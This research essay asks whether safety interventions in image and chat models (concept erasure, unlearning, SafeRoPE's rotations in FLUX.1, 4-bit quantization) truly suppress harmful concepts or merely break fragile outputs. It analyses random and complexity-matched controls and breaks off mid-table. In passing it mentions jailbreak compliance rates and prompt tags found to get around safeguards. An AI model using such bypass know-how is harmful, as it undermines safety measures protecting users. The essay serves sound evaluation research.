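# Whether safety interventions target harmful concepts or only break fragile ones

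## The fragility explanation and how to test it

A safety intervention is any change to an AI model, its internal activity or its input that aims to reduce harmful output. Developers may retrain an image model until it stops drawing nudity (concept erasure), remove hazardous knowledge from a chat model (unlearning), or add a vector to a model's internal activity to shift its behaviour (steering). They usually score an intervention by giving the model the same set of harmful prompts before and after the change and measuring the drop in harmful replies or images.

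That score can rise through either targeted suppression or general damage. Targeted suppression reduces harmful output more than harmless output of equal complexity and rarity. General damage weakens abilities that have no special connection with the harmful target, so harmful output falls along with everything else. In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) point out that, in the extreme case, a model that draws only black images would get a perfect score for removing nudity.

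Milder damage is harder to recognise, because harmful output may be unusually easy to break. A violent scene needs figures, objects and actions in the right arrangement, and dangerous instructions are useless if one step is wrong. According to the fragility explanation, harmful output falls because it is complex or rare and so fails first under any disturbance. *SafeRoPE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) prompted the question by reporting that, in the image model FLUX.1, random changes to the position numbers of a prompt's words left the images for most safe prompts intact but spoiled those for prompts requesting nudity, violence and certain art styles.

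Both explanations can be partly true of one intervention, which may target the harmful concept and also damage harmless ones. If fragility accounts for most of the drop in harmful output, simple harmful requests will still work, and users will have lost complex harmless output for little gain in safety.

### What the interventions change

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, which are numbers that are set during training and then stay fixed. The network processes a prompt by combining it with the weights layer by layer, and the intermediate numbers it computes are called activations. Editing the weights affects every later prompt, while editing the activations affects only the current run.

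Attention is the operation that lets one part of the input influence another. Models cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value. The head compares the token's query with the keys of the other tokens and mixes in the values of those that match best. In a prompt such as "a green banana and a brown dog", attention helps the model associate "green" with the banana. Large models run many heads in parallel, and Yang and colleagues report over 1,000 in FLUX-type models.

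Diffusion image models start from random noise and remove it over many steps, with an encoded version of the prompt guiding each step. Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older model that researchers still use heavily, removes the noise with a type of network called a U-Net. FLUX uses a transformer, which processes pieces of text and pieces of image as one sequence.

Chat models receive extra training that makes them decline harmful requests, a behaviour known as refusal. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, draws on earlier findings that refusal is concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply and depends on a single direction in the activations. Damage can therefore break refusal too. General damage to a chat model could raise harmful output by weakening refusal or lower it by degrading the content, so the fragility explanation predicts a fall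 only where the content degrades before refusal does.

Two further changes make models smaller. Quantization stores weights or activations with fewer bits. In the 4-bit copies that Kaya tested, each weight takes one of sixteen values, which shrinks the file to about a quarter of its size and gives nearly every weight a small rounding error. Pruning removes weights, layers or other parts of a trained model. Developers use both mainly to save memory and computing time, so they are convenient for studying how harmful output changes when nobody is trying to change it.

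### The product model

If an output needs k elements, and each is independently right with probability p, the whole output succeeds with probability p^k. Reliability engineers use the same calculation for machines. NIST's *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"*, a page in the US standards agency's engineering handbook, uses a series model to calculate a system's reliability from that of its components, and limits the model to systems that are not repaired.

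Now let some disturbance lower p from 0.98 to 0.90.

| Elements needed (k) | Success at p = 0.98 | Success at p = 0.90 | Fall in points | Fraction that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 8 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 21 | 77% |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 31 | 65% |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 47 | 43% |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 55 | 18% |

Testing the damaged model on single objects shows a small loss, but more than half of harmful images with ten elements disappear. An evaluator who counts those images may well announce a successful intervention, even though the calculation of these losses does not take harm into account.

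The surviving fraction is (0.90/0.98)^k, which keeps shrinking as k grows. The fall in percentage points, however, peaks near k = 19 and then declines, because the undamaged model already fails on most very complex prompts and its success rate has little room to fall. Fractions are therefore the fairer way to compare prompts of different difficulty.

The multiplicative idea appeared earlier in research on image models. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained small diffusion models on circles and triangles that varied in colour and size, leaving some combinations out of the training data. The ability to draw one missing combination, a small blue triangle, appeared late and suddenly, once control over colour had caught up with control over shape and size. In their toy version of the process, a model has a chance p of learning each of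 n abilities at every time step. If it learns them independently and never forgets one, the probability that it has all of them after t steps is (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n. Two features of the study weaken its support for the fragility explanation. Okawa and colleagues scored each image by multiplying the outputs of three classifiers, which builds some of the multiplicative shape into the measurement. They also studied how models gain abilities in training, whereas the fragility explanation applies the same arithmetic to losing them.

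Full-sized models provide a better check. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) contains 800 harmless prompts with 3 to 10 elements each, such as objects, colours, counts and positions. People marked every element in a sample of the resulting images. Under the product model, the success rate on a prompt with *n* elements is the single-element success rate raised to the power *n*. Averaging this for *n* from 3 to 10 gives the predicted success rate on whole prompts.

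| Image model | Single elements right | Whole prompts, predicted | Whole prompts, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 33.7% | 0.7% | 2.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 45.3% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 67.0% | 10.9% | 15.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 84.4% | 35.8% | 31.0% |
| Qwen-Image, with expanded prompts | 85.3% | 38.0% | 35.8% |

This is a decent fit for such a crude model. It misses partly because prompts differ in difficulty. An image model that gets most of an easy prompt right tends to get all of it right, which raises the observed figure. Elements within a prompt also differ in difficulty. Qwen-Image draws the requested objects 99% of the time but places them correctly only 60% of the time, and one weak element is enough to make the whole prompt fail.

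### When elements are not independent

The product rule fits long language-model tasks much less well. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models chains of up to 20 dependent software tasks. Multiplying single-task pass rates predicts that 41.4% of the 20-task chains would succeed. The observed rate was 74.4%, after excluding chains that no model could pass. Wan and colleagues suggest that the rate was higher because their grader did not recheck every intermediate step, and because a model that succeeds at the early tasks in a given setting tends to succeed at the later ones.

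An effective k, the exponent that would reproduce the observed rate, can express such a gap. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single tasks and 72.7% of the 20-task chains, so the twenty tasks behaved like about six independent ones. Counting the steps in a harmful answer can therefore greatly overstate how fragile it is.

Recovery from errors also matters. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) starts by assuming that every step has the same, independent accuracy, then reports that language models' accuracy does not stay constant over long tasks and that they may correct their own mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses the product rule only as a baseline, because recovery lets a run succeed after an error and dependence between steps can raise or lower the true success rate.

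Redundancy reduces the effect of damage. Suppose an output has ten elements, and each gets two independent attempts, of which only one must succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, an element succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^2. When p drops from 0.98 to 0.90, the probability that the whole output is right falls from 0.996 to 0.904, a loss of 9 points, compared with 47 without the second attempt. A chat answer that explains the same step twice has some of this redundancy, while a picture that must contain exactly three dogs has very little.

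The result also depends on the detector's criteria for harmful output. If it requires only eight of the ten elements, the detected rate falls from 0.999 to 0.930, and heavy damage looks minor. Detectors that apply a cut-off to a score can instead exaggerate damage. If scores follow a bell curve and the average harmful image lies one standard deviation above the cut-off, a disturbance that lowers every score by one standard deviation cuts detections from 84% to 50%. If the average lies three standard deviations above, the same disturbance cuts them only from 99.9% to 97.7%. Comparisons between harmful and harmless output therefore need equally strict scoring for both, or the scoring rule alone will create a difference.

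### The prediction that separates the explanations

Suppose an intervention lowers the chance of producing each element from p to q. If it only does general damage, the success rate for harmful output with k elements falls to (q/p)^k of its former value. The success rate for harmless output with k equally robust elements should fall by the same factor.

Targeting adds a factor t that applies only to harmful output, where t = 1 means no targeting and t = 0 means complete removal:

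harmful fraction surviving = t × (q/p)^k

harmless fraction surviving = (q/p)^k

Dividing the upper line by the lower one gives t. Suppose harmful images with ten elements fall from 0.82 to 0.10, while matched harmless images fall from 0.82 to 0.35. The surviving fractions are 12% and 43%, so t is about 0.29. In this example, general damage removed more than half of the harmful images, and targeting removed about 71% of the rest. We can calculate t without knowing p, q or k, but we need harmless prompts whose elements are as breakable as those in the harmful prompts. Finding such prompts is the main difficulty.

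### Complexity, rarity and harm

An output could be fragile because it is complex, meaning that many elements must be right together, or because it is rare, meaning that similar material seldom occurred in training. Researchers easily confuse the two because complex outputs are usually rare as well.

*ConceptMix* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) shows how closely a prompt's complexity is tied to its rarity in training data. The study generated harmless prompts that add between one and seven visual concepts to a single object, with 300 prompts at each level. All eight image models got worse as the number rose, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored close to zero at three added concepts. The study also examined 1,000 captions from LAION, a widely used collection of training images. Captions that mentioned an object covered 2.75 categories of concept on average and never more than six. Colour, which was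 among the easiest categories for the models, occurred in 476 captions, while spatial relations, among the hardest, occurred in only 20. The prompts with the most added concepts were therefore both complex and unlike almost anything in training, so the falling scores can't be used to determine which of the two caused the decline.

Okawa and colleagues came closer to isolating rarity. They kept the number of attributes fixed and varied how many training images showed one particular combination, from none to 300. Their model learned the colour change from about 10 examples but needed many more before the shape change appeared. Rarity can therefore weaken an ability even when complexity stays constant, and the size of the effect depends on the ability. The fragility explanation also needs a separate premise, that rare material breaks first when someone damages a finished model. Studies of rare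 facts in pruned and quantized language models test this premise.

A clean design would vary harmfulness, complexity and rarity independently. Among harmless prompts, a wedding couple with a white cake is complex but common, an obscure beetle is simple but rare, and Kamath and colleagues' "a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo" is both complex and rare. Harmful prompts span the same range, and some need only one unusual element. If an intervention removes simple, common harmful output but leaves complex, rare harmless output intact, fragility would explain little of the effect. Researchers should also match the prompts' success rates before the intervention, because a prompt that already failed half the time is easier to break than one that nearly always worked.

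### The controls

Size-matched controls apply an untargeted perturbation as large as the intervention. Kaya built two kinds for 4-bit rounding, one that shuffles the rounding error in each block of weights within groups of 64 and one that replaces the error with random noise of the same magnitude. If harmful output falls under the intervention and holds steady under the control, the size of the change cannot explain the fall, which rules out the simplest form of general damage. Researchers must measure the change that reaches the model, since steps such as clipping can shrink it. *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* (2026) therefore recommends reporting both the raw and the applied size, and also matching step counts and running time.

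Two changes of equal size can damage a model's general abilities by very different amounts. In a damage-matched control, researchers scale the untargeted perturbation until it lowers performance on general tasks as much as the intervention does. If the intervention still reduces harmful output more than the perturbation does, overall loss of ability can't fully explain the reduction. The general tasks should include complex ones, because one-element questions would barely reveal the damage in the worked example above.

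A complexity-matched control keeps the intervention the same but gives the model harmless prompts that are as complex and rare as the harmful ones. Komaei Koma and colleagues had a chat model remove only the nudity from prompts, turning "a naked man" into "a man". The fragility explanation fails if the model's outputs for the rewritten prompts remain intact, while the claim of targeted suppression fails if they collapse to the same degree as those for the harmful prompts.

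Such close rewrites are a weak test in one respect. Because they resemble the target concept, an intervention may affect them only because its target is too broad, without causing any general damage. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) therefore measures concepts that resemble the erased one separately from those that do not. Large and roughly equal losses in both groups indicate uniform degradation, while a loss confined to the similar concepts indicates imprecise targeting.

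Many methods edit particular heads, layers or neurons that are claimed to carry a harmful concept. A random-location control applies the same edit, at the same strength, to randomly selected parts. If this works just as well, the claim about location fails. If only the targeted parts work, the effect depends on which parts are edited, but it could still come from general damage, because those parts may matter for all complex output. This control therefore works best alongside complexity-matched prompts.

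A null change is one that should make no difference. It measures noise, and so rules out a third explanation, that the test results would have moved anyway. As a null change, Kaya used 8-bit copies of the models, which predict text almost exactly as the originals do. The judged label still changed for between 3% and 10% of the prompts, depending on the model, but the overall rate of harmful replies did not change significantly. Individual prompts whose label flips from harmful to harmless are therefore poor evidence that an intervention had an effect.

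A dose-response test applies the same change at several strengths and, where possible, in reverse. Kaya halved and doubled the rounding error and also flipped its sign. If the damage depends only on the size of the change, the reversed change should lower harmful output about as much as the original does. If it raises harmful output instead, size alone can't explain the effect. Half the difference between the forward and reversed effects estimates the part that depends on direction, and their average estimates the part that does not. An effect that grows smoothly with dose is weaker evidence, because random noise also does more damage as it gets stronger.

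### The share that a random control reproduces

One number can summarise the comparison between an intervention and a random control:

share = (base − random) / (base − method)

"Base" is the rate of harmful output before any change, "random" is the rate under the control, and "method" is the rate under the intervention. A share of 0 means the control had no effect, and a share of 1 means it had the same effect as the method.

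Kaya's figures for Llama-3.2-3B, a small chat model from Meta, illustrate the formula, although 4-bit rounding is not meant as a safety measure. The 4-bit copy complied with jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around refusal) 10.3 points less often than the original. Six random controls lowered compliance by 1.1 points on average, which gives a share of about 11%. The 95% interval for that average runs from a fall of 4.0 points to a rise of 1.8, so the share could be as high as 39% or somewhat below zero. Relying on a single random control would have been misleading, because one raised compliance by 6.5 points and another lowered it by 7.3.

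The formula subtracts rates, but the effects of damage and targeting may well multiply. In the earlier example, a random control that lowered the rate of harmful images from 0.82 to 0.35 would reproduce 65% of the fall to 0.10. On a logarithmic scale, which suits effects that multiply, it would reproduce about 40%. Both figures are valid, but because the percentage depends on the scale, it should be reported with the three underlying rates. The amount of incoherent output should be reported too, because a control that makes the model produce gibberish also lowers the harmful count.

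The share is most misleading when the random control keeps some of the targeting. Kaya's shuffled controls, which kept every error value inside its original group of 64 weights, lowered Llama's compliance by 4.8 points on average, a share of 46%. Kaya's other controls, made of fresh random noise, raised compliance by 2.5 points on average, so their share is negative. With three draws of each kind, the difference may be partly luck, but it would also be expected if some of the effect comes from how the error is distributed over the network.

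Yang and colleagues' comparison in FLUX retains much more of the targeting. They rotated vectors inside attention heads in random directions, but a risk score derived from unsafe prompts still guided the rotations, and one of the groups of heads they compared consisted of heads they had already identified as critical for safety. If random rotations of that group removed most of the nudity, the share would be high, but this would not establish general damage, because the choice of heads and the risk score could have caused the removal. A control for general damage has to be random in both direction and location, and its strength must not depend on how harmful the prompt looks.

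## Random positional changes in the FLUX image model

SafeRoPE is a method for stopping FLUX.1, Black Forest Labs' image model, from drawing nudity, gore, a copyrighted character or a particular painter's style. Yang and colleagues released it in April 2026 and published it at CVPR, a computer vision conference. The idea came from an experiment that fed the model random position numbers, and their results also include a baseline of random rotations. The paper therefore allows two comparisons between a targeted change and an untargeted one, and they give conflicting results for nudity.

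### How rotary position embedding works

Attention on its own ignores order, because shuffling the tokens would not change how well any query matches any key. Rotary position embedding (RoPE) supplies the missing information by rotating each query and key before the comparison. Mikaeili, Patashnik and colleagues (2026), in *Untwisting RoPE*, set out the steps:

1. Split the query and the key into pairs of numbers. Each pair is an arrow on a flat sheet.
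2. Give every pair its own speed, θ. The fastest pair turns by 1 radian (about 57 degrees) per position, and the slowest by roughly a ten-thousandth of that.
3. Turn each arrow by its speed times the token's position. A query at position m turns by mθ, and a key at position n turns by nθ.
4. Multiply each query pair with the matching key pair and add up the results.

For one pair, the result is

|q| × |k| × cos(α + (n − m)θ)

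where |q| and |k| are the lengths of the two arrows and α is the angle between them before the rotation. The positions enter only through their difference, so the match depends on how far apart the tokens are and not on where they stand. The table shows the cosine for arrows that match perfectly at the start (α = 0).

| Positions apart | Fast pair (θ = 1) | Medium pair (θ = 0.1) | Slow pair (θ = 0.001) |
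|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | −0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 10 | −0.84 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 0.15 | −0.99 | 1.00 |

Moving a token by three positions turns a perfect match in the fast pair into a near-perfect mismatch, but barely changes the match in the slow pair. Slow pairs therefore compare what tokens contain, largely regardless of position. *Latent Fusion* (2026) describes this division in FLUX.2, the successor to FLUX.1, where content determines the match in roughly the slower half of the pairs on each spatial axis. Mikaeili and colleagues likewise found that attention followed meaning more closely when they kept only the slow pairs.

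### Every word at position zero

FLUX.1 gives each token three position numbers, and each number controls its own part of the query and key. Greenberg (2025), in *Demystifying Flux Architecture*, worked out this scheme from the model's source code because the developers had published no technical description. For a piece of the image, the second and third numbers are its row and column. A 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image becomes a 64 by 64 grid of pieces, so the piece in row 10 and column 20 gets (0, 10, 20). The 512 slots for text tokens all get (0, 0, 0), the same position as the top-left piece of the image.

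Any two words are therefore zero positions apart, and each piece of the image is equally far from every word. The rotation doesn't encode word order, so that information has to come from T5, the language model that encodes the prompt for FLUX.1.

Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, confirmed that text encoders supply information about each token's position. They tried to predict where each of 230,000 tokens from image captions fell in its sentence, using only the token's encoded form. For all three encoders they tested, they predicted the exact position of most tokens.

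FLUX.1 gives all the words in a prompt the same position, so there is no order to scramble. Assigning random positions instead puts the words at different distances from one another and from each part of the picture, an arrangement absent from the model's training. T5's output still preserves the word order, but the attention heads now receive conflicting signals about distance.

Results from FLUX.1 may not carry over to other models, which would react differently to random positional changes. *Mover360* (2026) describes how FLUX.2 Klein gives each text token its own index on a separate axis, and the *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes ordinary one-dimensional positions for text. Random changes would disturb the order that these models were trained to use.

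### Which images survive random positions

Yang and colleagues randomly changed text positions and image positions separately. Changing the image positions ruined the picture, while changing the text positions barely affected image quality and mainly disrupted the depiction of nudity, violence and certain art styles. They concluded that simple concepts, which are often safe, are insensitive to position, whereas complex concepts, which are often unsafe, depend on it strongly.

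In their account of the mechanism, a subject phrase such as "nude girl" rarely produces an unsafe image in FLUX.1 by itself, but surrounding it with a scene description and a string of style words makes one much more likely. If an unsafe image needs several tokens to act together, putting those tokens at random distances could weaken the connections between them.

Yang and colleagues also concede that the method damages harmless output. Random text positions slightly disrupted long passages of lettering inside images and caused trouble with complex images more generally. They write that the perturbations lack precision and may degrade complex safe content, so they developed a targeted version.

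This is close to the fragility explanation, but the evidence for it is thin. Yang and colleagues describe the outcome in words and example images, without success rates. They also do not measure complexity independently of whether an image broke, so they risk calling a concept complex because its image broke. Art styles fit this explanation poorly, since a painting in Van Gogh's manner needs no particular count or arrangement of objects and does not seem more complex than an ordinary street scene.

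Spingarn and colleagues provide firmer evidence on harmless prompts, although they degraded the encoded text and left the rotary positions unchanged. They replaced each token's encoding with an average of its encodings in unrelated sentences, which removes all the information the encoder had added from the rest of the prompt. One version also removed word order, and another kept it. A vision-language model then compared the resulting images with normal ones from the same prompts.

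Removing both context and order still produced images at least as good as normal ones for more than 40% of prompts in most tests, though usually for fewer than half. Simple prompts often still worked, while complex ones needed the order information. When Spingarn and colleagues kept the order and removed only context, FLUX.1 Schnell, a fast version of the model, matched or beat its normal images for 90% of single-object prompts but only 57% of long, detailed ones. A disturbance unrelated to safety can therefore leave simple requests mostly intact while noticeably harming complicated ones.

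Lettering again did badly, at 37%. Spingarn and colleagues attribute this to their averaging, which erased the change that quotation marks make to the encoder's representation of a word. Lettering may therefore fail for reasons specific to it, and should not be used as a proxy for complexity in general.

How well a model tolerates these changes on simple prompts also depends on its type of network. Under the same treatment, the older U-Net models SDXL and Stable Diffusion 2.1 matched their normal images only 4% and 0.2% of the time, respectively. A disturbance that is mild for FLUX.1 could severely disrupt the models that many concept erasure studies use.

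Independent work suggests that harmless composition depends on rotary positions. *Head-wise Adaptive Rotary Positional Encoding for Fine-Grained Image Generation* attributes weaknesses in spatial relations, colour cues and object counting to standard RoPE. A model needs to handle all three to follow complex harmless prompts.

### How SafeRoPE targets its rotations

Different parts of FLUX rely on position to different degrees. *FreeFlux* tested the model's layers by altering rotary positions and found no straightforward relation between a layer's depth and its reliance on position. SafeRoPE works at the finer level of single attention heads, adding a rotation to selected queries and keys without changing the position numbers.

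Yang and colleagues first built a set of unsafe prompts called Unsafe-1K, each combining a subject, a scene template and a list of modifiers. A typical prompt places a nude figure in a neutral scene, then adds "cinematic", "horror art" and similar tags that an earlier study had found to help get around safeguards. They ran such prompts through FLUX.1 and recorded the queries and keys for the subject's tokens, collecting 1,000 vectors of 128 numbers in each attention head.

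Singular value decomposition then summarised each collection by finding the direction that accounts for as much of the vectors as possible, then the best direction at right angles to it, and so on. The first r directions, with r far below 128, form the head's "unsafe subspace".

A vector's latent risk score is the fraction of its squared length that lies in this subspace:

score = |Pq|² / |q|²

Here P keeps only the part of the vector q that lies in the subspace. The score is 0 if q is perpendicular to the subspace and 1 if q lies entirely inside it. If q has length 5 and its part in the subspace has length 3, the score is 9/25, or 0.36.

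The decomposition uses only unsafe vectors, so its main directions might simply represent people, or some feature most tokens share. The choice of heads guards against this. For each head, Yang and colleagues computed the fraction of vectors scoring above 0.7 on unsafe prompts, subtracted the same fraction for safe prompts, and kept the head if the difference was at least 0.5. A head with 80% on unsafe prompts and 20% on safe ones would qualify, but one with 90% and 60% would not.

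In the selected heads, SafeRoPE rotates the part of the vector inside the subspace and leaves the rest unchanged:

new q = U exp(score × A) Uᵀq + (I − UUᵀ)q

The columns of U are the r unsafe directions, I is the identity matrix, and A is a learned matrix that sets the direction and size of the rotation. If r were 2, A would contain a single angle, and a vector with a score of 0.5 would turn by half that angle. The rotation preserves a vector's length and barely changes vectors with scores near zero. Attention shifts when a high-risk vector turns much further than the vectors it is compared with.

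Training adjusts A by rewarding any departure from the original FLUX.1's predictions on unsafe prompts, without specifying what the model should draw instead. It also penalises such departures on ordinary captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of photographs with descriptions. The learned rotation is therefore a disturbance too, but a selective one, and comparing it with a random rotation can show how much the training adds.

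### The random baseline

Yang and colleagues included such a baseline, called "Rand". The table gives the percentage of images from FLUX.1-dev in which a detector found the unwanted concept. The last two columns are new calculations that are not in the paper. They use these percentages in the formula for the share that a random control reproduces, first directly and then on a logarithmic scale.

| Concept and prompts | Original | Random rotation | Learned rotation | Random share | Random share, log scale |
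|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore ("Bloody") | 68.1 | 26.0 | 15.5 | 80% | 65% |
| Van Gogh's style | 76.7 | 24.6 | 19.2 | 91% | 82% |
| Pikachu | 62.4 | 26.4 | 13.3 | 73% | 56% |
| Nudity, Unsafe-1K | 38.8 | 35.2 | 15.4 | 15% | 11% |
| Nudity, I2P | 10.3 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 42% | 38% |

For gore, Van Gogh and Pikachu, random rotations alone produced most of the drop in rate seen with learned rotations. Given only the original and learned rates, readers would have attributed the whole drop to the learned rotation. For nudity on Unsafe-1K, random rotations barely changed the rate, while learned rotations more than halved it.

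The random rotation baseline also compares well with five earlier safety methods that Yang and colleagues ran on the same model. In the Van Gogh test it beat all five, with a rate of 24.6% against 26.0% for the best and 57.5% for the worst. For gore, it came within one percentage point of the best. It was the weakest of the six for Pikachu and for nudity on Unsafe-1K, where the earlier methods reduced the rate to between 18.6% and 23.3%. Removing Van Gogh's style from FLUX.1 is therefore poor evidence that a method is targeted, but a large drop on Unsafe-1K is harder to get by accident.

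Some of these differences could be due to chance. The I2P test used 854 prompts from an existing benchmark of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, so the three rates correspond to about 88, 76 and 60 images. If we treat the runs as independent samples, the 95% interval for the effect of random rotation ranges from a rise of 1.4 points to a fall of 4.2. The true share could easily be zero rather than 42%, and the gap between 42% and the 15% on Unsafe-1K is little evidence of a real difference.

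The other three concepts had only 99 prompts each. Most of the published rates do not correspond to a whole number of images out of 99, so it is unclear how many images were used. If each prompt yielded one image, the gap between random and learned rotation for Van Gogh would be about five images, too few to show that learning helped. Random rotation lowered the original rates by 36 to 52 points, far more than chance would explain for a single set of rotations. A different random draw might still have given a different result, as Kaya's six random controls did.

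### What "random" covered

The interpretation of the shares depends on what the baseline, Rand, randomised. Yang and colleagues describe it in only one sentence, saying that it uses random rotations to verify that the learned matrices are effective. That purpose suggests they replaced only the learned matrix, A, and kept the unsafe subspace, the risk score and the selected heads. If Rand worked like their comparison of head groups, which kept the risk score, it tested only the learned direction, and an 80% share for gore would not be evidence of general damage.

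However, Rand's three scores on ordinary, harmless captions are identical for all four concepts. If Rand had used separate heads and subspaces for nudity, gore, Van Gogh and Pikachu, the harmless images would have differed at least slightly, and some of the scores should have differed too. SafeRoPE's scores do vary from concept to concept. Yang and colleagues may therefore have used one random rotation for all four concepts, or run the harmless test once and copied the result.

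If Yang and colleagues used one rotation throughout, built from the heads and subspace for nudity, it removed most of the gore, Van Gogh and Pikachu images, which it was not aimed at, and barely affected nudity. Targeting would be a poor explanation for that result. If the rotation was random in every respect, the shares measure general damage directly. The code is public, so another team could run three versions separately: one with only a random direction, one with random heads as well, and one with no risk score.

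The SafeRoPE paper also does not say whether the random rotations were as large as the learned ones. If they were smaller, that alone could explain why they removed little nudity. Scores on harmless images offer a rough check. Random rotation lowered the VQA Score, in which a vision-language model judges whether an image fits its caption, from 87.5 to 86.5, while SafeRoPE's version for nudity raised it to 88.7. By this measure, random rotation did more damage to ordinary images yet removed much less nudity, which counts against general damage as the explanation for SafeRoPE's nudity result. However, the check is biased in SafeRoPE's favour because its training penalised changes to MS-COCO images and the test captions came from the same collection.

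### Whether complex prompts break first

After random rotation, 91% of the nude images survived, compared with 42% of the Pikachu images and 32% of those in Van Gogh's style. If harmful output failed because it is complex, random rotation should have affected Unsafe-1K most. Yang and colleagues combined a subject, a scene and several modifiers in its prompts because unsafe images in FLUX.1 depend on such combinations. By contrast, "Pikachu on a hill at sunrise", part of one of the test prompts, describes one famous character in a simple setting.

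Rarity does not support this explanation either. Pikachu and Van Gogh are presumably common in the training images, while the original FLUX.1 already avoids nudity on most of the I2P prompts, which Yang and colleagues attribute to safety mechanisms built into the model. Weak abilities should break more easily than strong ones, but the strong ones, Pikachu and Van Gogh, broke here.

A defender of the fragility explanation could answer that a complicated prompt is not the same as a complicated image. The nudity test uses NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts, and an image counts as nude if it contains a single one detected with a confidence above 0.65. The image can lose its scene, lighting and "horror art" and still count. In the product model, the prompt has many elements, but the image needs only about one of them to pass the detector's threshold. Several modifiers may also push towards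 the same result, which gives the prompt some redundancy. This defence is reasonable, but anyone who makes it accepts that these nude images were not fragile, and so needs another explanation for a fall in their number.

The detectors make comparisons between concepts uncertain. For gore, Van Gogh and Pikachu, Yang and colleagues used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, to compare each picture with the phrase "a photo of a" followed by the concept. They do not state the similarity cut-off they used to calculate the rates, and it may have exaggerated the fall. This seems especially likely for Van Gogh's style, since a painting is a poor match for "a photo". A single detector scored both nudity sets, and the more heavily composed prompts in Unsafe-1K held up at least as well as those in I2P. On Unsafe-1K 91% of images survived, compared with 86% on I2P, a difference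 well within chance.

Another result in the same paper suggests that Van Gogh's style does not break under just any rotation. Yang and colleagues applied the rotations learned on FLUX.1-dev, unchanged, to FLUX.1 Schnell. The rate for Pikachu fell from 65.2% to 17.3%, nearly as low as with rotations trained for Schnell itself. The rate for Van Gogh fell only from 41.1% to 39.7%, although rotations trained for Schnell cut it to 24.6%. If the style were fragile in general, slightly misdirected rotations should have destroyed it. This is only a hint, because Schnell produced the style less often in the first place and the numbers of images are small.

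Changing the size of the rotated subspace gives similar results for nudity. With r = 2, the learned rotation left 34.0% of Unsafe-1K images unsafe, hardly better than the random baseline. With r = 10, it left 21.6% unsafe, compared with 15.4% for the final version, and the rate on I2P rose to 11.1%, slightly above that of the unmodified model. Rotating more dimensions should not have increased nudity if any disturbance were enough to remove it.

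The two experiments conflict. Yang and colleagues report that random text positions strongly suppressed nudity. In the other experiment, random rotations inside the attention heads hardly suppressed it. The disturbances differ in kind and perhaps in size, and rates are available only for the second. Both results could be right if FLUX.1's ability to generate nudity depends on words sharing the same position but withstands other damage. But that would be a specific weakness, whereas the fragility explanation predicts failure under any disturbance.

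### The missing harmless prompts

Neither experiment included a complexity-matched control. Yang and colleagues measured quality on harmless prompts using 1,000 captions from MS-COCO. Most describe everyday scenes, such as a red stop sign, and the scores are averages over all the captions. Random rotation could have ruined the few elaborate scenes while lowering the average score by only one point.

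With SafeRoPE, VQA Score on ordinary captions fell only for pictures of people, from 88.4 to 87.7. It rose for food, from 87.2 to 89.8, and also for scenery and a mixed category. The drop is small, but pictures of people are the category closest to nudity, so slightly imprecise targeting would produce this pattern. General damage should have lowered the other scores as well.

The missing test would use harmless prompts with as many parts as those in Unsafe-1K, for example a clothed figure in the same scene with the same modifiers, alongside prompts that specify colours, counts and positions. Researchers have run such composition benchmarks on versions of Stable Diffusion with concepts erased. For FLUX.1, the test would need many prompts, because the undamaged model already fails on most complex ones, as Kamath and colleagues found. Running the same prompts under random positions, random rotations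 and learned rotations would show what fraction survives each change. That comparison is needed to tell whether the nude images that SafeRoPE removed were easier to break than harmless images of the same complexity.

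## Nudity removal in Stable Diffusion and lost composition

The SafeRoPE paper doesn't report composition tests, but Komaei Koma and colleagues ran them in April 2026 on 17 versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, modified by various methods to stop the model from drawing nudity. In July, *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compared eight existing safety methods with its own new method. Several methods removed nearly all nudity and left most harmless composition intact, which general damage can't easily explain. Others broke the model, so their perfect removal scores are poor evidence of targeting.

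### Seventeen versions of one model

Komaei Koma and colleagues applied 16 erasure methods, one of them in two settings, to the same Stable Diffusion 1.4 model, so the differences between the resulting versions come from the methods. They measured removal on 200 nudity-related prompts from I2P, and composition on two sets of harmless prompts, T2I-CompBench++ and GenEval. T2I-CompBench++ scores eight skills, including colour, texture, counting and object placement. GenEval checks whether an image contains one requested object, two objects, or objects with the right colour, number or position.

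The complexity-matched control used the 200 I2P prompts, rewritten without the nudity, and a visual question-answering model scored the images.

The unmodified model scored 0% on removal because all 200 prompts produced nudity. If the team chose the prompts for that reason, even a change unrelated to nudity would seem to remove some of it, because the changed model would produce slightly different images and a few would happen not to contain nudity. The study didn't test such a change, so it can't show how large this effect is. The effect would make low removal rates, such as 32% for the FMN method, hard to interpret, but would matter little for rates near 100%.

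The table shows eight of the versions. The last three columns give changes relative to the unmodified model.

| Method | Nudity removed | Mean composition (T2I-CompBench++) | Single objects (GenEval) | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EraseDiff | 100% | −83.7% | −93.9% | −92.7% |
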